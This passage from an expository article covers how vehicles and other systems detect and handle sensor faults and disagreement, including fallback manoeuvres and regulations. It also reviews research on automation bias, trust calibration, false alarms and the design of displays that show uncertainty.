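The repaired distance is the camera reading plus a learned correction, which draws on a forecast from recent readings. The output moves gradually from the measured value to the repaired one, whereas a gate only accepts or rejects a reading. However, the formula always treats the camera as the faulty sensor, so if the lidar is wrong, *w* still rises and the software alters a correct camera reading.

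Tsai and colleagues tested this indoors on a model car that had to stop at a sign. Their attack covered the sign in the camera image for half a second to three seconds.

| Condition | Successful stops | Average braking delay in successful stops |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 of 30 | 0.16 seconds |
| Attack, no correction | 5 of 30 | 2.65 seconds |
| Attack, with correction | 24 of 30 | 0.19 seconds |

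Most of the remaining failures came from the three-second attacks, which lasted longer than the software could bridge. The count is slightly uncertain, because the paper describes ten runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops. The driving trials also did not test the correction without an attack, so they don't measure how often it disrupts normal driving.

A system can check whether position estimates conflict by comparing their full probability distributions instead of a single distance. In *Multiagent Sensor Fusion for Connected & Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Navigation Safety*, Saxena, Isukapati and colleagues compare one car's estimate of an obstacle's position with the combined estimate from nearby cars. Their score counts the percentiles at which the two distributions differ by no more than 5 per cent. In one example the score was 85, below the required 95, which indicated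 that the car had probably missed something. The method assumes that only a minority of the cars have bad data.

A system can also compare the speed calculated from one sensor's distance readings with the speed measured by another sensor. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 40 metres and, a tenth of a second later, at 39. Those readings imply a closing speed of 10 metres per second, but the radar measures 15. If each camera distance has a standard error of 0.1 metres, the speed calculated from two of them has a standard error of 1.4 metres per second, so the gap is about 3.5 times that error. Measuring over a full second would reduce the error to 0.14 metres per second, but the car would travel 15 metres in that time.

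### Disagreement without a fault

Sensors often disagree about whether an object exists, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every such mismatch would do so almost constantly. Cao and colleagues ran separate camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes without injecting any faults. Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the camera found 8.6 per cent, and only the lidar found 22.4 per cent. Thus, only one detector found 45 per cent of the objects that were detected at all. That share was 25 per cent within 10 metres of the car and more than half beyond 30 metres.

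Many of these mismatches are harmless. A roof lidar may detect objects beyond a parked car that blocks the view of a camera behind the windscreen. A lidar that scans all around the car will report objects outside a forward camera's view. The monitor therefore has to compare only the region both sensors can observe, and preferably only the part that matters for safety.

Aslam and colleagues calculate such a zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. In their test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera detector classified it as a truck, while the lidar detector found a few points and no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor stopped the car. Their design relies on a majority among several detectors, but the test car had only two, which is too few to identify the faulty one.

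The zone must also allow for the monitor's delay. A car at 15 metres per second needs about 24 metres to stop. If the monitor waits for three frames at 10 frames a second before it raises an alarm, the car covers another 4.5 metres, so a zone of 24 metres would be too short.

### Brake for either detector, or only for both?

Suppose two independent detectors each miss 2 per cent of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of clear cases. The designer can let the car brake when either one reports an obstacle or only when both do:

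| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms in clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2% | 0.5% |
| Brake if either reports | 0.02² = 0.04% | 1 − 0.995² ≈ 1% |
| Brake only if both report | 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% | 0.005² = 0.0025% |

If the detectors' misses are correlated, the either-detector rule will miss more than 0.04 per cent.

If a car makes ten independent decisions a second on a clear road, braking when either detector reports an obstacle causes a false alarm about every ten seconds, while braking only when both do causes one about every 67 minutes. In practice, false alarms tend to persist over several frames, so they come in bursts, but the difference in rates still explains why designers are tempted to require agreement.

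Whether a system should brake when either detector reports an obstacle or only when both do depends on how much harm each error does and how common obstacles are. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains an obstacle. Over a million cases, braking for either detector prevents about 39 misses and adds about 9,940 false alarms compared with requiring both, so it is better if one miss is worse than about 250 false alarms. If obstacles are a hundred times rarer, a miss has to be worse than about 25,000 false alarms.

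At walking pace on an empty street, a false alarm causes only a jolt, so braking when either detector reports an obstacle is easy to justify. At motorway speed with a lorry close behind, a needless stop could kill someone, and so could hitting an obstacle. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half with corrupted perception. False alarms in the form of phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did missed objects and late information.

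A car can also use both rules, slowing gently when either detector reports an obstacle and braking hard when both do. With the figures above, it would respond in some way to 99.96 per cent of obstacles and brake hard in only 0.0025 per cent of cases with no obstacle. About 4 per cent of obstacles would at first get only the gentle response, which is acceptable if slowing early gives the other detector time to find them.

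### From a wider error to a full stop

The same principle applies to conflicts in general, because a system can respond with increasing severity as the evidence of a fault grows:

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the stated uncertainty | The disagreement is small or brief | The planner may ignore the larger error |
| Drop a channel | The monitor has isolated the fault | The system may drop the sound channel |
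| Slow down | The remaining channels are good enough at lower speed | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Restrict the task | One function has failed, such as the side radar needed for lane changes | The car may already be changing lanes |
| Hand over | A person is ready to drive | The person needs time to understand the situation |
| Stop | No safer way of continuing remains | The car may stop in a dangerous place |

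Dropping a channel can also impair other sensors that rely on it. *CARE* (2026) describes a lidar that concentrates its measurements on selected areas, partly by using a camera to find new objects. When the camera failed during a session in a garage, the lidar still worked, but some newly appearing objects received only 1 to 5 measurement cells, compared with 117 to 123 in areas that the system was already covering.

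The system also needs a rule for returning to normal. If it restores a channel after one good reading, an intermittent fault can make it repeatedly drop and restore that channel. Designers therefore usually require more consecutive good readings to restore a channel than consecutive bad readings to drop it.

### When stopping or handing over is dangerous

Engineers call the state a fallback is meant to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which normally means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Typical fallbacks, according to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), are slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre planned without regard to the surroundings should not be called minimal risk, and that simply stopping may leave an unacceptable risk.

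Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars drive at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the second driver then brakes equally hard, the second car needs a gap of 22.5 metres to avoid a collision. With only 15, it hits the front car at about 10 metres per second. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, and the second driver still brakes at 7, the gap shrinks by only about 6 metres. But the front car then needs 37.5 metres to stop instead of 16, which is too far to avoid a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

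Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, studied this problem for cars that a person drives by radio link. Many designs brake to a standstill if the link fails. The researchers simulated that response in about 186,000 starting situations based on recorded traffic on an urban road, and found high collision rates for any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill. They offer the result as evidence that such collisions are plausible, not as an estimate of their frequency. The driver behind can see a red light or a child in the road, but not a lost connection or a failed sensor.

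Where a car stops matters as much as how it brakes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, while a hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. But reaching the shoulder requires a view of the lanes in between, so a car that has lost its side sensors may have to choose between a blind lane change and a stop in traffic. In San Francisco, pulling over itself caused harm because a person was under the car.

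Handing over control avoids an immediate stop, but the system must keep driving until someone takes over. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 300 metres during a ten-second handover. If the fault has left the car unable to detect obstacles, the system can't drive safely for those ten seconds. Handing over to a remote operator has the same problem, and also depends on the radio link and on images from sensors that may be faulty.

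### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while a driver stays available to take over. It requires manufacturers to handle conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for example by making the car slow down. A single perception malfunction should not create a hazard. When the system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless a severe failure has occurred. It switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

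The regulation now allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking at the permitted rate. The ordinary procedure therefore depends on the car still perceiving the road adequately for more than half a kilometre after the system requests a takeover.

Rules for remote driving are less specific. Germany's regulation requires a system, separate from automatic emergency braking, that can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but Brettin and colleagues point out that it does not specify what that system must be able to do. The UK Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommends that operators address the loss of connection in their safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. The Commission recognises that if a vehicle stops in its lane, another may hit it, but leaves developers to show that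 their solution is safe enough.

### A simple controller as backup

A large trained network is too complex for engineers to prove safe, but they can sometimes prove properties of a much simpler program. The *Simplex architecture* combines the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple, safe backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup need not match the learned controller's abilities. It may only be able to brake.

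The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 24 metres to stop but the monitor switches only 20 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, even if its braking program has been fully verified.

A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which it can bring the system back to its target. If engineers can prove only a small region, the monitor has to take over early and often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculate the safe region for its current conditions. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults into a path-following task, and that the learned controller had more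 room to operate.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on obstacle detection. Its backup uses a geometric lidar program that provably detects an obstacle if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is its distance and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre tall only within 20 metres. To stop within that distance, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared must drive no faster than about 13.6 metres per second.

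They made a learned driver miss a stationary obstacle in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each version:

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10 routes |
| With lidar backup | No collisions; finished no routes | No collisions; finished 1 route |
| With lidar backup and lane information | No collisions; finished no routes | No collisions; finished 7 routes |

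The backup prevented every collision, but without lane information it also stopped for obstacles that were not in the way. The car never completed a run with an obstacle in its lane, partly because the test ended whenever the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety program gave the planner the obstacle's position so that it could steer around it, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

The lane information comes from the learned system that the backup is supposed to guard against. Bansal and colleagues prove that using it preserves the original guarantee if lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. But both use the same sensor data, so glare, for instance, might make the system misplace the lane and miss the obstacle at the same time. The backup might then ignore an obstacle directly ahead. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such simultaneous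 faults.

The guarantee also assumes that every sensor works correctly and that obstacles are not moving towards the car. If fog cut the lidar's guaranteed range from 20 to 10 metres, the safe speed in the example would fall from 13.6 to about 8.8 metres per second. The backup can enforce this lower limit only if another monitor detects the lidar's reduced range.

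## How far should a person trust a fused display?

When monitors and backup controllers can't handle a fault, many systems depend on a person to notice it. That person often sees only the fused estimate on a screen and has to decide how much to trust it.

### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems, Lee and See separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator who has no time to check a system may rely on it without trusting it much.

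Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system more when it is more reliable and less when it is less reliable. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, as when the officers of the *Royal Majesty* followed a false position for more than a day. Too little trust leads to *disuse*, in which people reject a system that would have helped them, like the paper mill operators in Lee and See's example who rejected automatic controllers.

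Trust that matches a system's average performance can still be badly wrong at a given moment. Suppose a car's display is right 99 per cent of the time in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog. If a fifth of the driving is in fog, the display is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. A driver who always assumes it is 95 per cent accurate is slightly too cautious in clear weather and far too confident in fog.

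Lee and See therefore argue that trust should follow changes in the system's capability as well as being correct on average. A large change in capability should produce a large change in trust, which they call good *resolution*. Trust should also be specific to the function and to the moment, which matters especially when sensors are only partly redundant. If mud covers the camera of a car that also has radar, the driver can keep relying on the displayed distance to a lorry but should stop relying on the displayed traffic signal.

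### What one clean value leaves out

A fused display makes it hard to judge how far to trust a value, because it usually doesn't show how many sensors support the value or whether their readings agree. Filtering also removes jumps and flicker that might have made someone suspicious.

A polished picture can increase trust without being more accurate. Lee and See cite experiments in which people relied more on a target-detection aid when its images were more realistic, and in which pilots were more likely to follow advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Degraded images had the opposite effect, so a designer could make an uncertain object look less solid.

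People can also misread the age of the data. Many pilots can see a weather map that a service provider assembles from NEXRAD, a network of ground radars across the United States. The NTSB (2012) warned that the weather data can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown on the screen. The displayed age is the time since the provider assembled the map, not since the radars measured the weather, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. A storm moving at 30 knots travels 10 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a gap between storms on the map may have closed.

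The NTSB's alert cites two fatal accidents in which pilots near fast-changing storms had these maps. Knowing about the delay doesn't seem to be enough to prevent accidents. An article in Aviation Week says practically every pilot knows about it, but its writer found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD. In several, the pilot misinterpreted the display. Nobody counts the flights on which the map helped a pilot avoid a storm, so these accidents don't show that the map does more harm than good.

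Pilots respond to disagreement between sources when they can see it. In *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) showed airline crews two pictures, one representing the aircraft's own radar and the other the ground-radar map. They analysed 12 crews on simulated flights between New York and Miami. Sometimes both pictures showed a storm ahead, and sometimes only one did.

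The crews' confidence that the storm existed averaged 92 out of 100 when both pictures showed it, and 68 when only the ground-radar map did. Their confidence that they should turn aside rose as they flew closer if their own radar showed the storm, but not if only the map did. A merged picture with a single storm symbol would have hidden whether both sources showed the storm. But the experiment did not include a merged picture, so it can't show that separate ones lead to better decisions. The crews also had up to three and a half minutes for each decision, which a driver would not have.

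### Following the aid and waiting for it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated display or alert instead of checking other evidence. It leads to *omission errors*, in which people miss an event because the aid did not alert them to it, and *commission errors*, in which they follow the aid even though other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error with an imperfect decision aid.

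*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

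| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students far more likely to miss events it had not announced, and they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions while the correct information was on the same screen. Removing the aid would still not have been sensible, because it improved the overall score.

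Excessive trust does not fully explain these errors. The students estimated that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. They relied on it too much despite underrating it, perhaps because tracking the target took most of their attention. Even so, those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to make fewer errors.

Other research supports the importance of workload. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks often missed failures of a highly reliable automatic system, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. People still performed poorly when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and infrequent faults. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people catch more failures when an aid is less reliable, but one study found that they still caught fewer than people working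 without an aid.

People may also believe that they checked when they didn't. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that they often remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. An investigator therefore can't treat a crew's memory of a cross-check as proof that it took place.

Researchers disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Studies that did find bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it.

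Wrong advice can mislead experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a 2017 meta-analysis of clinical decision aids in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26 per cent. That analysis drew on a small body of research, mainly on tasks such as reading heart traces and prescribing drugs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. A ship's officer may therefore not follow two-thirds of wrong readings, as students did, but we can't assume that training and professional pride reduce the figure to zero.

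### Showing confidence that changes

The best evidence for showing users a system's uncertainty comes from a study of aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and advise on it. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence change during the flight.

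The pilots who saw updates to the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that showing up-to-date confidence can improve what people do as well as what they say about their trust, although it comes from only one aid and one type of emergency.

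It also matters whether a display shows a condition or gives a command. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was correct, but when it was wrong, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, particularly if the display had given them commands. Sarter et al. conclude that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, showing the condition may be safer than giving a command.

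Results from driving are similar. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, drivers in a simulator saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, they had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. They also rated the system as more trustworthy.

A good uncertainty display may lead drivers to watch the road less when the system is working well. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) cites a study by Helldin and colleagues, which found that drivers who could see a scale of the car's ability looked away from the road more often but took over better when they had to. If the scale is accurate, this is how drivers with calibrated reliance should behave. If the scale is wrong, the same drivers will be looking away when they most need to watch the road. This could happen if a network supplies the scale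 and underestimates its own uncertainty during an unfamiliar fault.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested whether explaining an AI system's advice made people less likely to follow it in parole decisions. The 48 participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of 6.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, so the experiment does not rule out a modest benefit.

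Agreement is also a crude measure, because people should agree with advice that is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a better measure, which counts the cases where someone gives the right answer and then changes it to match the aid's wrong one.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), in its review of earlier research on people, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on advice, but reduce it when they make checking the advice easier than doing the task unaided. A driver can check a pedestrian icon against a small camera picture at a glance, but a list of the network's internal weights would be little help.

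### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault is present in one case in 10,000. An alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely in 0.1 per cent of cases without one. Among a million cases, the result is:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | About 1,000 | About 998,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are real (99 of roughly 1,099). An alarm is still very informative, because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.01 per cent to about 9 per cent, a factor of about 900. When there is no alarm, the probability falls to about one in a million.

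If the system checks one case a minute, however, the operator hears an alarm about every 15 hours and a real one only about once a week. There is about a 39 per cent chance (0.91¹⁰) that the first ten alarms are all false, in which case an operator who judges by those ten will conclude that the alarm is useless.

If operators answer alarms only as often as the alarms are right, they will answer about 9 per cent of them. If they also can't tell real alarms from false ones, they will catch about 9 faults in 100, instead of the 99 they would catch by answering every alarm.

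A quick check is usually the appropriate response to such an alarm. If each check takes 30 seconds, an operator spends about five and a half minutes on checks for every fault found. That is worthwhile on a ship or in a power station, but a driver at motorway speed does not have 30 seconds.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing critical events, and that the resulting false alarms can make people respond more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the *cry wolf* effect. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes the same design choice in software that searches sonar images for underwater mines.

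The effect is inconsistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the warnings were highly reliable. Earlier results differ on how much false alarms reduce people's responses. One study found a benefit, because people who had learned to ignore a poor system were less affected when it missed something.

False alarms tend to make people slower to act when an alarm sounds, while misses tend to make them check more when it is silent. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment with 68 people monitoring simulated drones, notes that researchers still do not know whether this difference comes from trust or from false alarms being more noticeable.

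*Graded alarms* keep information that a single alarm discards. Most monitors calculate a score and sound the alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose 70 of the 99 real alarms have a very high score, but only 10 of the 1,000 false ones do. The system can then give two levels of warning:

| Level | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| Caution | 29 | 990 | 3% |

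The monitor is no more accurate than before, but operators now have a good reason to act immediately on an urgent warning. They may stop responding to cautions altogether, and would then miss 29 faults. If possible, a caution should therefore trigger another automatic check.

Colour and sound also affect how people respond. Lee and See cite evidence that people comply more with urgent-sounding warnings even when many are false. By removing a chime from one of its alerts, Tesla could therefore have made drivers less likely to respond, although no published test establishes that.

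### The person as a redundant channel

A safety case may count the operator as an extra channel that will catch the display's errors. As with a second sensor, the benefit depends on how often the operator fails when the display is wrong, not on their overall failure rate.

Suppose a display is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 hours. The table uses the error rates from Skitka's first experiment to give a sense of scale:

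| What the person does | Display errors that they fail to catch | Uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the fused value | 100% | Every 1,000 hours |
| Follows wrong instructions as often as the students did | 65% | Every 1,500 hours |
| Misses unannounced events as often as students with the aid | 41% | Every 2,500 hours |
| Misses events as often as students without the aid | 3% | Every 33,000 hours |

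The last row shows what a designer would predict from testing people without an aid. The rows above it are closer to what happened when those people had one. A designer who measures people's failure rate without the display and multiplies it by the display's failure rate may overstate the protection by a factor of more than ten.

Difficult cases can make the problem worse. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on avoiding ship collisions in which researchers made their aid err more often on harder problems, because real automation probably does too. People are also more likely to err on hard problems. Fog, for example, degrades a car's camera and the driver's view at the same time.

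Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka's second experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found no significant difference in either omission or commission errors. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people watched independently and every event was equally easy to miss, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or 0.6 events out of six.

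The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, which probably took attention away from monitoring. This makes the comparison harsh but not unrealistic, since co-pilots have other work too. Skitka also cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Each person may check less because someone else is also responsible.

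A second person would be more useful with separate evidence. If two officers read the same fused position, the second can catch a mistake in reading it but not an error in the position itself. If one reads the fused position and the other takes radar bearings of the coast, they are much less likely to share an error. They still have to compare results aloud. The two pilots of West Air Sweden 294 had different displays in front of them, but the difference did not help either pilot.

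### What a display should show

The research supports some features of a good display directly. Others follow from the way sensor faults work, but still need testing.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Confidence that changes with conditions | Tested with pilots and drivers, with good results |
| The state of the world instead of a command | Tested with 27 pilots and an icing aid |
| Which sensors support the value, and how reliable each one is | Tested in a laboratory detection task; inference for vehicles |
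| Age of the oldest data that affect the value | Inference from weather-map accidents |
| Size of any disagreement between sensors | Inference, with some support from Bliss and colleagues |
| Tasks that the system can no longer do | Inference |
| The word "Verify" beside each instruction | Tested by Skitka; no effect |

Lee and See describe a laboratory task in which brightness showed how reliable each of several sources of information was. Participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. A car's display could similarly draw an object in solid colour when two different sensors detect it and in outline when only one does.

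Showing what the system can no longer do may be the most valuable of the untested features. With a message such as "Traffic lights not detected; distance to vehicles still available", the driver doesn't have to work out the consequences of "camera blocked". As indirect support, Lee and See found that people can keep using faulty automation appropriately if they know about the fault and can work around it. They also report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently.

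A display that always showed the source and age of every reading, along with every disagreement, would be too cluttered to read, especially in a car. It would be better to show a simple picture while the sensors agree and add detail when they don't. The display should also flag old data according to how far things could have moved since the reading, because a radar picture two seconds old may be fine on a ship but not in a car on a motorway.

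### How to check it

A user can check a fused display against evidence that does not feed into it. The check is useful if the suspected fault would not change both the display and the evidence. A false satellite position also shifts the ship on an electronic chart, so a navigator cannot use the chart alone to check the position, but can compare it with the depth of water under the keel. For a driver, the most direct check is the view through the windscreen, unless fog or glare has obscured that as well.

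How often to check depends on how fast an error could grow. If the largest tolerable error is *E*, the smallest error that the check can reveal is *e*, and the error grows at rate *d*, the longest safe interval is

*T* = (*E* − *e*)/*d*.

Suppose a ship can tolerate a position error of 2 nautical miles and a radar bearing can reveal an error of half a mile. An error too small to detect at one check can then grow by about 1.5 miles before it reaches the limit. The officers should check at least every three hours if the position drifts at half a knot, and every 45 minutes if a current could carry the ship at 2 knots. They should base the interval on the fastest plausible drift and shorten it to allow time to turn the ship.

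This formula does not cover sudden errors. A driver at 30 metres per second who first sees an obstacle the system has missed when it is 100 metres ahead reaches it in 3.3 seconds, so checking the road every minute would be almost useless. Either the driver has to watch continuously, or the designer has to stop counting the driver as protection against that fault.

| Advice for users | Evidence |
|---|---|
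| Learn about omission and commission errors | Tested by Skitka; reduced commission errors only |
| Take over monitoring by hand from time to time | Tested in a flight simulation; improved later detection of failures |
| Make an estimate before looking at the aid's answer | Tested with AI advice; inference for sensor displays |
| Feel responsible for the result | Linked to more checking among pilots, but not shown to cause it |
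| Use an independent check at an interval set by possible drift | Inference |
| Stop relying on a value after an unexplained conflict | Inference |

In Skitka's experiment, students who learned about both kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their published account of the crew study. It is apparently easier to train people to question an instruction in front of them than to look for something nobody has mentioned.

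Practice may help people notice when automation fails. Lee and See describe a simulation in which participants took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes and were then substantially better at noticing failures. The effect of accountability is less clear. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt responsible did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

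A user should stop relying on a displayed value when it conflicts with an independent reading, when the display loses the only sensor suited to the task, or when the data are so old that a hazard could have moved into the user's path. The user can do this without knowing which source is wrong. For example, an officer whose chart shows deep water while the echo sounder shows a shoal can slow down and turn towards water that both sources show to be safe, then look for a third source to find out which is right.
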